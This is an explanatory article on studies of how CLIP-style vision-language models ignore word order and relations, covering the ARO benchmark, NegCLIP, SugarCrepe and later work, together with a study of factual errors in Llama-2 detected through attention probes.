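# Research by James Zou, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues on failure modes of vision-language and language models

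## Who did the research, and how the models it studied work

Mert Yuksekgonul, who did doctoral research in computer science at Stanford University, led two studies of how AI models fail. The first is about vision-language models, which process images and text together, for example to judge whether a caption fits a picture. The second is about language models, which generate text. James Zou, one of Yuksekgonul's two doctoral advisers, co-wrote only the first study.

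In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave BLIP, a vision-language model, a picture of a horse eating grass and two captions, "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP assigned a probability of 81% to the second caption. The two captions contain the same words and differ only in what eats what. A model behaves like a bag of words when it responds to which words a caption contains but ignores their order and relations.

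The other failure is getting facts wrong. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, for the birth years of 13,631 basketball players. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gave the right year for 18% of the players. The 13-billion version was right for 22% and the 70-billion version for 66%. Even among the fifth of its answers to which the smallest version assigned the highest probability, 46% were wrong.

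### The authors

Yuksekgonul wrote the first paper with Federico Bianchi, Pratyusha Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and James Zou, all at Stanford. It appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a large annual machine-learning conference, and the second paper appeared there in 2024. Each had circulated the year before, so some citations date them to 2022 and 2023.

The 2024 paper has eight authors: Yuksekgonul, Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Erik Jones of UC Berkeley, and Suriya Gunasekar, Ranjita Naik, Hamid Palangi, Ece Kamar and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research. According to a footnote, the work took place at Microsoft Research, where Yuksekgonul interned with Nushi in the summer of 2023. Zou appears only in the acknowledgements, as one of thirteen people thanked for support and comments.

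Yuksekgonul's own research programme connects the papers. On a Stanford web page from the third year of the doctorate, Yuksekgonul describes the work so far as "making machine learning models more reliable, and their failures more predictable", and names Zou and Carlos Guestrin as advisers, as does a page from the following year. Yuksekgonul and Zou kept working together after both papers. Stanford Profiles' *All Publications* includes a 2025 article in *Nature* by Yuksekgonul, Zou and others on TextGrad, a method that improves AI systems by passing a language model's written criticism back through the systems' parts.

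Zou has also co-written several later studies of language-model failures. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (November 2025), Zou, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy at acknowledging a user's stated belief fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. *ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions about how to reason, such as which language to use. Even the best open model tested complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu, El and colleagues had teams of four models discuss benchmark questions and then vote. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, and they still scored below it when the prompt named the expert.

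### How CLIP matches images and captions

The main model studied in the 2023 paper is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. They first tried a network that predicted the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. A simpler system that predicted only the caption's bag of words learned to recognise objects three times as fast. Replacing prediction with the task of matching images with captions sped up learning by another factor of four, so the researchers used that task to train CLIP.

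CLIP has two encoders, neural networks that each turn an input into a vector (a list of numbers). One encoder takes an image and the other takes a caption. The text encoder receives the words in order, so CLIP's design doesn't force it to ignore word order. But the encoder turns the whole caption into a single vector, and CLIP can use information about who does what to whom when comparing the caption with an image only if that vector retains it.

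CLIP scales both vectors to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Training adjusts the encoders so that this number is high for matching pairs and low for mismatched ones, which is called contrastive training. For each batch of N images and their N captions, CLIP computes the similarity of every image with every caption, producing a similarity matrix with N rows and N columns. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held more than a billion mismatches.

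The loss, the number that training reduces, treats each row as a multiple-choice question: which of the N captions belongs to this image? If S<sub>jk</sub> is the similarity of image j and caption k, the loss for row j is

$$\ell_j = -\log \frac{\exp(s\,S_{jj})}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s\,S_{jk})}$$

The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption, and the loss shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. The factor s controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect this probability. During training, CLIP learns the value of s, which starts at about 14 and cannot exceed 100. Each column has a loss of the same form for matching a caption to the right image. CLIP's overall loss is the mean of the average row loss and the average column loss.

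Two invented pairs are enough to follow the calculation. One photograph shows a horse eating grass, the other a dog on a sofa, and the encoders produce these similarities:

| | "the horse is eating the grass" | "a dog is lying on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|
| Horse photograph | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Dog photograph | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With s = 10, the first row becomes 3 and 1, whose exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7. The right caption therefore gets 20.1 / 22.8, or 88% of the probability, for a loss of 0.13. In the second row the right caption gets only 62%, for a loss of 0.47. Down the columns, the right photographs get 73% and 82%, for losses of 0.31 and 0.20. The row losses average 0.30 and the column losses 0.26, so the loss for the batch is 0.28. Guessing would give 0.69. The main weakness is the similarity of 0.20 between the dog photograph and the horse caption, which is too high, and the next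 training step will push those two apart.

*Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style account of the field, describes CLIP's supervision as relying "solely on pairwise identity matching". CLIP learns which caption came with which image, but receives no separate signal about which word goes with which part of the picture. In the small batch above, the word "horse" alone is enough to match the correct caption to its image. If the text encoder gave "the grass is eating the horse" the same vector as the correct caption, the loss would not change, because the batch does not contain the swapped sentence.

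The similarity matrix is also used for retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, in a large set. The usual score is Recall@1, the share of searches in which a right item ranks first. In the example, each photograph's own caption ranks first, so Recall@1 for captions is 100%. If the similarity between the dog photograph and the horse caption were 0.28 instead of 0.20, the horse caption would rank first for both photographs, and Recall@1 for captions would drop to 50%. Recall@1 for images would stay at 100%, because the horse caption would still fit the horse photograph slightly better, by 0.30 to 0.28.

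Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured retrieval on the 5,000 test images of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. CLIP's top result was correct in 50.3% of searches for captions and 30.1% of searches for images (a measure called Recall@1). A random pick of an image would be correct once in 5,000 tries, so these are strong results. BLIP, the model that favoured the grass-eating-horse caption, did much better, with 81.4% and 63.5%.

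### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model such as Llama-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the 2024 experiments, the model always chose the most probable token, added it to the sequence and repeated the calculation. This procedure generates a fact such as a birth year the same way it generates any other text, without looking it up or checking it.

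Each token starts as a vector, which a stack of layers then changes step by step. Each layer adds the outputs of a feed-forward network and an attention operation to the vector. The feed-forward network processes each token by itself, while attention draws information from earlier tokens when the model processes a later one. Information can therefore pass between tokens only through attention.

Each birth-year prompt contains a question, such as what year Michael Jordan was born, and the opening of the answer, "The player was born in". The model has to continue from the word "in", whose vector initially holds no information about Jordan, so attention has to bring that information from earlier tokens. Each layer contains a number of attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every token up to the current one. The weights add up to 1. The head multiplies a transformed copy of each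 token's vector by that token's weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum to the current position. If a head puts a weight of 0.6 on "Jordan" and spreads the remaining 0.4 thinly over the other tokens, the name will usually dominate that sum. If the weight on "Jordan" is 0.01, the head passes on almost nothing about the name, though another head may still supply it. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all, and the largest version has 5,120.

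Earlier research had traced this route for correct answers. As Yuksekgonul and colleagues summarise it, when a model completes "LeBron James professionally plays", the feed-forward networks retrieve the link to basketball at the tokens of the name, and attention then carries it to the last token, where the model uses it to produce the answer. Much less was known about what happens inside a model when it answers wrongly, which the 2024 paper investigates.

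### Probes, confidence and AUROC

Researchers can study a model's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from that activity. The researcher runs the language model on many questions, records some of its internal numbers, and marks each answer as right or wrong. The probe then learns a weight for each recorded number, so that the weighted sum predicts the mark. Training the probe does not change the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on questions that were not used in its training. A good score means that the internal numbers carry information about correctness, but it does not show whether they cause the answer to be right. The 2024 paper's SAT Probe is a probe of this kind that uses attention weights as its input.

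An alternative to any such probe is the model's confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which requires no extra training. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of their probabilities, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give a confidence of 0.72. But confidence measures how likely a piece of text is as a continuation under the model, not how likely it is to be true. Yuksekgonul, Linjun Zhang, Zou and Guestrin had also examined how the reliability of a model's confidence varies with how rare the input is.

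The 2024 paper compares a probe with confidence using AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, three correct answers with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 form six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

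The measure depends only on the ranking. Halving every score in the example would leave it at 0.83, and it does not require choosing a score above which to trust an answer. It can therefore be high even when many answers are wrong. On the basketball questions, the confidence of the smallest Llama-2 has an AUROC of 0.82, although 46% of the answers in its most confident fifth were wrong. This is partly because the model was right about only 18% of the players, so even a perfect ranking would have left about one wrong answer in ten in that top fifth.

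## How vision-language models miss word order and relations

BLIP finds the right caption among thousands in most searches, yet it scored a caption in which the grass eats the horse higher than one in which the horse eats the grass. To measure how common such errors are, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the Attribution, Relation and Order benchmark (ARO), which has more than 50,000 test cases. Each case pairs an image with one correct caption and one or more wrong captions that contain the same words in a different order. A model passes if it gives the correct caption the highest score. The closest earlier test, Winoground, has only 400 cases, and some of them also require common sense or knowledge of the world.

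### How ARO works

The relation and attribute cases come from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 images in which people labelled the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The researchers discarded every object that took up less than a quarter of the image's width or height. They then chose pairs of different objects, cropped each image to the smallest box that held both, and filled in a template. For a relation, this gives a caption such as "the horse is eating the grass", and the wrong caption swaps the two objects. They removed symmetric relations such as "near", because the swapped caption would also be true.

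This produced 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. Another 28,748 cases test attributes, for example by pairing "the crouched cat and the open door" with "the open cat and the crouched door". Each case has two captions to choose from, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The word-order cases use captions from COCO and from Flickr30k, a similar collection of captioned photographs. The model must pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. One version shuffles only the nouns and adjectives, which turns "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" into "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". Another shuffles every word except the nouns and adjectives. The other two split the caption into groups of three words and shuffle either the groups or the words within each group.

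A pure bag-of-words encoder cannot do better than chance on any of these cases. It produces the same vector for the correct caption and the reordered one, so both captions get the same score for any image, however good the image recognition is.

A model can also score 50% if it responds to word order but links it to the image wrongly half the time. A model that scores far below chance cannot be treating captions as bags of words, because it must respond to word order to consistently prefer the wrong caption.

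### What the 2022 models scored

The researchers tested CLIP and BLIP along with X-VLM and FLAVA, two other vision-language models of the time.

| | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | FLAVA | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59% | 59% | 73% | 24% | 50% |
| Attributes | 62% | 88% | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| COCO order | 46% | 32% | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Flickr30k order | 59% | 37% | 47% | 13% | 20% |

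(The paper's main text gives 63% for CLIP on relations in one comparison, but both of its appendix tables have 59%.)

CLIP behaves most like a bag-of-words model on relations and attributes, but its order scores are more than twice the chance level, so it uses word order to some extent. BLIP and X-VLM are good at attributes and much weaker on relations. FLAVA clearly responds to word order, but in the wrong direction. It chose the wrong caption for about three relations in four and was right in only 12% of the 1,684 cases with the relation "on".

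The relation scores also show little about how the models did on the two most common relations, "to the left of" and "to the right of". These supply 7,741 cases each, together 65% of the total, and every model scored between 49% and 52% on them. They barely affect the reported scores because the researchers used macro averages, which average the accuracies for each relation with equal weight. "Grazing on", with ten cases, counts as much as "to the left of". A model that guessed on these two relations but answered every other case correctly would have a macro average of about 98%, although it would be wrong in almost a third of all cases.

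High scores on ARO also need caution because a blind model, which reads the captions without seeing the image, can often pick the right one by ruling out an implausible alternative.

### Why retrieval does not require word order

Standard retrieval tests had not revealed these weaknesses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that this is because retrieval rarely depends on word order. Among the captions of 5,000 photographs, few mention both a horse and grass, so those words alone rule out most of the others. To test this, they shuffled the words of every caption in the COCO and Flickr30k test sets and ran the searches again. Separately, they cut each image into nine pieces and shuffled the pieces. The table gives Recall@1 for captions on COCO.

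| | BLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shuffled | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 71.0% | 42.0% |
| All words shuffled | 69.0% | 34.1% |
| Image pieces shuffled | 59.4% | 28.4% |

The paper describes the losses of most models as "marginal", which fits some results but not CLIP's. With all words shuffled, BLIP kept 85% of its original score, while CLIP kept 68%. On Flickr30k, CLIP fell from 78% to 59%. Part of the drop may occur because shuffled text no longer reads like a caption, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the loss of information about relations. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives is more informative, because the result still reads like a sentence but gives objects the wrong properties and roles. CLIP then kept about five sixths of its score. These results suggest that word order helps with retrieval, but that a model can do well without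 much of it.

Contrastive training uses the same task as retrieval, and its batches rarely contain captions with swapped words, so a model can reduce its loss while ignoring word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore call this a shortcut, meaning a strategy that succeeds at the training task without the understanding people expect the task to teach.

The shuffling experiment shows that this shortcut is available, but not that training led the models to take it, which the paper presents as a hypothesis. An earlier study cited in the paper gives the hypothesis some support. Ajinkya Tejankar and colleagues trained contrastive models on bags of words instead of full captions and found little loss in image classification.

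Some of the best evidence comes from a control experiment in the paper's appendix, in which the researchers fine-tuned CLIP (trained it further) on COCO's images and captions with the ordinary contrastive loss. Its Recall@1 rose from 50% to 59% for captions and from 30% to 42% for images, but its COCO order score fell from 46% to 36% and its Flickr30k order score from 59% to 50%. CLIP became better at retrieval and worse at recognising a correctly ordered caption, as one would expect if attention to order does not help with retrieval. However, its relation score rose from 59% to 63% and its attribute score from 62% to 65%, which fits the explanation less well. The researchers also ran this experiment only once.

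Newer models still have this problem. *CompoSET* (October 2026), a benchmark built on controlled single edits, covers 22 dual encoders, which encode images and text separately as CLIP does, including recent ones such as SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2. The dual encoders scored at or below chance, although most beat chance on older benchmarks. Larger models did only modestly better.

### Where the information is lost

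The shortcut explanation covers why training fails to teach relations, but not where a trained model loses the information. An encoder might never record which object has which property. Both encoders might record it, but in forms that do not match. Or one vector per image and one per caption might be too little to compare. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested these possibilities, along with the role of the training data. Most of them use synthetic scenes to study attribute binding (linking each property to the right object), so they bear more directly on ARO's attribute cases than on its relations.

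#### The encoders and the match between them

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP's image and text encoders separately. They trained linear probes to predict the colour of a particular object in two-object scenes from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects. On combinations of colour and object absent from the probes' training data, the probes were 96% accurate with the image vector alone and 100% accurate with the caption vector alone, compared with 12% for guessing. But when CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was only slightly more accurate than chance.

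If both vectors contain the information, the problem may be how they are aligned. To test this, the researchers multiplied each caption vector by a matrix before comparing it with the image vector. They trained the matrix on correct and swapped captions and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy on CLEVR rose from 58% to 95%. A matrix cannot separate two captions with identical vectors, so CLIP's caption vectors must already have differed in a usable way. On ARO, a matrix trained on COCO raised CLIP's relation score from 63% to 82% in their tests, but its attribute score only from 63% to 69%.

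High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe can extract information that a network never learned to represent. A follow-up study, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), also probed encoders with random weights. Probes identified the objects in a scene 60% of the time from the untrained text encoder and 71% of the time from the untrained image encoder, compared with 100% and 96% from CLIP's trained encoders.

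Scenes with two objects are also an easy case. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used images with 18 coloured shapes and estimated how much of the information about which objects are present an image model retains. Their main test used DINOv2, an image model trained without text. Like CLIP's image encoder, it divides an image into small patches and computes a vector for each, plus one summary vector. The summary vector retained 48.5% of the information, while the patch vectors together retained 92.2%.

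Huang and colleagues joined CLIP's summary vector to the average of its patch vectors and tested the result on a similar set of coloured shapes. Once the colours and shapes present were known, the combined vector held 48% of the remaining information about which colour went with which shape. CLIP's image encoder may therefore lose much of this information in crowded scenes, probably when it condenses many patches into one vector.

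#### The comparison of single vectors

In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) attribute these failures to how the models compare images with captions. Each case in their test has two CLEVR-style images and two captions with swapped properties. A model gets credit only if it matches both images and both captions correctly, and CLIP scored 1.4%.

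The researchers then kept CLIP's encoders fixed and changed how they compared the image with the caption. They cut the image into many crops and split the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", keeping the full caption as well. They matched each piece of text to its most similar crop and averaged the similarities. CLIP's score rose to 24.9%, mostly because its score on colour swaps rose from 1.5% to 76.5%. It reached only 4.7% on size swaps and fell from 3.3% to 2.5% on quantity swaps.

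Splitting the caption in advance makes the matching much easier, since a phrase such as "black cat" names only one object and CLIP can't pair the colour with the wrong one. Miranda and colleagues therefore also trained a small network on COCO photographs to do the matching without splitting the caption first. It scored 15.1% on the CLEVR-style test when given the vectors of all image patches and caption tokens, but only 1.2% when given just the two vectors that CLIP normally compares. Fine-tuning all of CLIP gave at most 1.9%.

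This seems to contradict the success of the matrix, which also worked with only two vectors. The difference probably lies in the training data. Koishigarina and colleagues got their 95% by training and testing on CLEVR scenes, whereas Miranda and colleagues trained on photographs and tested on synthetic scenes. The single vectors seem to contain binding information that is recoverable for a familiar kind of scene, but not in a form that transfers easily to another kind.

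#### Whether the limit is fundamental

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a stronger claim. They argue that no model that compares single vectors by cosine similarity can both recognise objects and bind attributes to them. Their argument starts from an image of two objects, x and y. Its vector should be close to the vector of each object, so they take it to be the sum of the two, scaled to length one. Giving object x an attribute a should change its vector only slightly, and should move it towards the text vector for a. If x has attribute a and y has attribute b, the image vector is then, apart from the scaling,

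$$\big[(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{x} + p\,\mathbf{a}\big] + \big[(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{y} + q\,\mathbf{b}\big]$$

Here **x** and **y** are the image vectors of the two objects, **a** and **b** are the text vectors of the two attributes, δ is a small constant, and p and q set the size of the two shifts. The brackets show which attribute belongs to which object but don't change the sum, so an image with the attributes swapped gets the same vector.

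Kang and colleagues instead compute the similarity of every caption token with every image patch and train a small network that takes the resulting grid as input. Theirs is one of the few experiments in this group that test relations. On What's Up, a test of spatial relations on which guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose from 30.5% for CLIP to 63.7%. The method gets some help from replacing the grid rows for words such as "left of" with fixed codes.

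The impossibility argument depends on addition, but the researchers' conditions for recognising objects require only that right matches score higher than wrong ones. Uselis and colleagues found that a model can achieve this in other ways. They trained dual encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with up to two objects, again comparing single vectors by cosine similarity. In their largest setting, which had 125,000 possible objects, encoders trained on 40% of the objects could almost perfectly tell the objects in a scene from versions with swapped properties, even though every object in the test was new to them. Encoders trained on 30% performed below chance. The scenes in the main experiments were lists of symbols, but encoders that received images gave similar results.

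The successful encoders combined properties in a way that resembles multiplication. An invented example shows why this helps. If red is 2, blue is 3, cube is 5 and sphere is 7, adding all four numbers gives 17 both for a red cube and a blue sphere and for a blue cube and a red sphere. Multiplying each object's color by its shape before adding gives 31 for the first scene and 29 for the second.

CLIP has no such regular rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene. For objects the networks had not seen, the colours and shapes present could usually be identified from the predicted vectors, but for CLIP's image encoder, the right objects could be identified at most 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that CLIP in effect memorises individual combinations, which would make it hard for its two encoders to produce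 matching vectors for unfamiliar ones.

#### The training data

If single vectors can support binding, the training data may explain why CLIP's vectors don't support it. In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) trained small CLIP models from scratch on images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and three other attributes. They matched features of the data, such as how many objects and attributes the captions mention, to a sample of 100 captioned images from the web. The trained models chose the correct caption over a swapped one 50% to 54% of the time, depending on the attribute. Larger models trained with larger batches scored only 50% to 74%.

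The researchers then changed the data so that every image showed two equally prominent digits and every caption described both, with an average of 3.5 attributes each. The small models now scored 62% to 95%, and the larger models trained with larger batches scored at least 98% on every attribute.

The individual effects fit the shortcut explanation well. More than 90% of the web images had at least one object that stood out, and a model can often match such an image to its caption by that object alone. Captions with too few attributes rarely require binding, but too many also reduced it, probably because a long enough list of words identifies an image by itself. Digits described with a vocabulary of 33 tokens are far simpler than photographs, so the best proportions for real data may differ.

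Gurung and colleagues also added swapped captions to the realistic data, which is part of the remedy Yuksekgonul and colleagues had proposed. Binding accuracy rose to between 55% and 77%. For most attributes, this was well below what the same small models achieved on the improved data.

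## Training on swapped captions, and how much it teaches

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on real photographs, using swapped captions and similar images as hard negatives, which are wrong examples close to the right ones. The resulting model, NegCLIP, does far better than CLIP on ARO, but its lead shrinks on tests whose false captions read more naturally.

### How NegCLIP's training works

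The researchers made false versions of the captions on COCO's photographs, using a program that labels parts of speech and swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. Their example is "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water". Swapping nouns gives "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water", and swapping verb phrases gives "The horse is drinking the grass and the zebra is eating the water". A caption can have up to five false versions, and each pass through the data uses one of them. The researchers dropped captions that had no false version.

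They also used CLIP to find the three most similar images for every photograph. During training, one of the three joins the batch, along with its true and false captions. The photograph of the horse and zebra may then share a batch with another photograph of a zebra, so the word "zebra" alone no longer identifies the right one.

A batch of N images now has 2N captions, and the similarity matrix has N rows and 2N columns. If the true captions fill the first N columns, the loss for image j is

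$$\ell_j = -\log \frac{\exp(s\,S_{jj})}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \exp(s\,S_{jk})}$$

This is CLIP's ordinary row loss with the false captions added to the sum. Only the true captions have column losses, because no image matches the false ones.

Suppose a batch holds a photograph of the horse and zebra and a similar one with the caption "a zebra is standing in a field". A bag-of-words encoder gives each swapped caption the same vector as the original. If the first photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other, it has the same similarities with the swapped versions. With s = 10, the right caption would get 73% of the probability in ordinary training, for a loss of 0.31. With the swapped captions included, it gets 37%, for a loss of 1.01. The extra 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Better recognition of horses and zebras can't remove it; the encoder has to give the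 swapped captions different vectors from the originals. If the photograph's similarity with both swapped captions falls to 0.10, the right caption gets 61% and the loss drops to 0.49.

However, the encoder can achieve this without learning what the swap means. A swapped caption is wrong for every photograph in the batch, so a model can also reduce the loss by giving a low score to any caption that reads like one.

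### What improved on ARO

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP for five passes through COCO, in batches of 1,024 on a single graphics card. The table compares NegCLIP with the original CLIP and the control, CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives.

| | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| COCO order | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Flickr30k order | 59% | 50% | 91% |
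| ImageNet (image classification) | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| COCO Recall@1, captions | 50% | 59% | 56% |
| COCO Recall@1, images | 30% | 42% | 41% |

The paper's main text describes the relation gain as a rise from 63% to 81%, but in this table 63% is the control's score. NegCLIP does slightly worse than the control elsewhere, losing two points on ImageNet and up to three points of Recall@1 on COCO and four on Flickr30k. The researchers did not test the false captions and the similar images separately, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

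The gain on attributes is modest. The paper calls NegCLIP comparable to X-VLM and BLIP on this test, but they scored 87% and 88%.

The gains on relations are uneven. Accuracy rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 52% to 86% on "on", but fell from 56% to 29% on "behind" and from 64% to 43% on "under". On "to the left of" and "to the right of" it went from 49% to 50%, still chance level. Because these two relations make up 65% of the cases, NegCLIP could have answered at most about 68% of all relation cases correctly, despite its macro average of 81%.

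The control scored 88% on "wearing" and 34% on "behind", so most of the rise on "wearing" and most of the fall on "behind" came from fine-tuning on COCO, not from the hard negatives. NegCLIP scored 75% on "in front of" but 29% on "behind". A model would produce this pattern if it preferred captions that name the nearer object first, whichever relation they state.

### Tests that a model can pass without the image

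The main criticism of ARO is that its false captions often read oddly. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 17 CLIP models with two blind models, which see the captions but not the images. One, Vera, scores how plausible a statement is, and the other scores its grammar. A blind model came first on nine of ten tasks from three benchmarks. The table gives the results for ARO.

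| | Better blind model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 62% | 54% |
| Attributes | 83% | 63% |
| COCO order | 74% | 45% |
| Flickr30k order | 76% | 52% |

(The relation scores for CLIP are lower here than in the original paper, probably because Hsieh's team averaged over cases and not over relations.)

Vera also scores well above NegCLIP on attributes, at 83% compared with 71%. A model can therefore get a high score on ARO without any understanding of images.

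Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe, a benchmark of 7,512 cases with more natural false captions. They asked ChatGPT to replace, swap or add an object or attribute, or to replace a relation, while keeping the sentence fluent and sensible. For "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", an older rule-based method produces a caption in which a fence stands behind a woman. In ChatGPT's version, an elephant stands behind a fence and looks at a woman. The researchers checked the new captions against the images and removed any that were true.

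A final filtering step removed the clues that Vera and the grammar model had used. For each case, the researchers subtracted each blind model's score for the false caption from its score for the true one. They then kept equal numbers of cases with each pair of differences and with the opposite pair, so each blind model was right about half the time.

In the table, NegCLIP's advantage is smaller on this benchmark than on older-style false captions for the same kind of COCO images. The control is again CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives.

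| | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older-style swaps | 72% | 69% | 94% | 100% |
| Older-style shuffles | 72% | 63% | 90% | 96% |
| SugarCrepe swaps | 63% | 71% | 75% | 99.5% |
| SugarCrepe replacements | 81% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| SugarCrepe additions | 75% | 86% | 87% | 99% |

NegCLIP beat the control on swaps by 25 points with the older captions but by less than five with SugarCrepe's. Another version, trained on false captions with "no" or "not" inserted, scored 99.5% on captions of that kind but did no better than the control on SugarCrepe's swaps. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise how the false captions were made, and that earlier tests had greatly overestimated the gains.

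#### Whether filtering solved the problem

SugarCrepe has a similar weakness. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks and found biases in most. One of their blind models was a caption generator trained on web images and COCO but tested without any image. It chose the caption whose tokens were more probable on average, and scored 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for CLIP.

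It was right in 98% of cases with an added object and 78% of those with swapped attributes, compared with 77% and 64% for CLIP. CLIP did better on replaced objects, 91% to 72%. Caption length is a separate clue, because adding an object makes the false caption longer. Llama-2 was right in 92% of the added-object cases when it chose by total probability, which favours short captions, and in 16% when it chose by the average per token.

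Filtering with a model removes only the clues that model detects. The grammar model used for filtering scored 53% on SugarCrepe, but another model from the same family, trained for a different language task, scored 68%. Udandarao and colleagues therefore recommend drawing true and false captions from the same source and offering several of each. They also recommend requiring models to match several images and captions at once, so that a fixed preference for one caption cannot succeed.

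#### Why low scores remain informative

These biases make high scores harder to interpret than low ones. A model that scores 90% may have compared the caption with the image, or may just have recognised an odd sentence. But a model that scores 55% on cases that a blind model can solve has used neither the image nor the wording to tell the captions apart. CLIP failed even though the bias gave it an extra way to succeed, which supports what Yuksekgonul and colleagues set out to show, that it is insensitive to changes in word order.

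CLIP models do badly even on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, which read naturally, so their failures are probably not just due to strange captions unlike any in real use. None of the 17 models exceeded 68% on swapped objects or 75% on swapped attributes, while humans scored 99% and 100%. The largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 62% and 75%. The original diagnosis of CLIP therefore holds up much better than the original evidence for training on swapped captions as a remedy.

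#### NegCLIP with the wrong image

*Flow-CLIP* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether NegCLIP uses the image. It kept ARO's captions but gave the models either a different test image for each case or one fixed image for all of them.

| | Right image | Different image | One fixed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, relations | 63% | 41% | 52% |
| NegCLIP, relations | 81% | 55% | 66% |
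| CLIP, COCO order | 48% | 8% | 8% |
| NegCLIP, COCO order | 87% | 20% | 34% |

NegCLIP clearly uses the image on COCO order, where its accuracy falls from 87% to chance when the photograph is swapped for a different one, so it isn't only detecting scrambled sentences. But on relations it beats CLIP by 18 points with the right image and by 14 with the wrong one, so much of that improvement may come from favoring plausible wording.

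### When a changed caption keeps its meaning

In NegCLIP's training, every altered caption is wrong. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested whether such training teaches a model to treat any altered caption as wrong in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (ECCV 2024). They used hard positives, which are captions altered slightly without changing their meaning.

Each case in their test has an image, two true captions and one false caption. In the 28,748 swap cases, which come from ARO's attribute test, the true captions might be "the black cat and the carpeted floor" and "the carpeted floor and the black cat", and the false one "the carpeted cat and the black floor". Another 27,443 cases replace a word. For example, the true captions might be "fabric on black table" and "fabric on ebony table", and the false one "fabric on white table".

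The usual test requires only that the original caption beat the false one. The stricter test requires both true captions to beat it.

| | Replacement, usual | Replacement, strict | Swap, usual | Swap, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| Their model, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 74.3% | 60.5% |
| Their model, with hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 73.2% | 61.1% |
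| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

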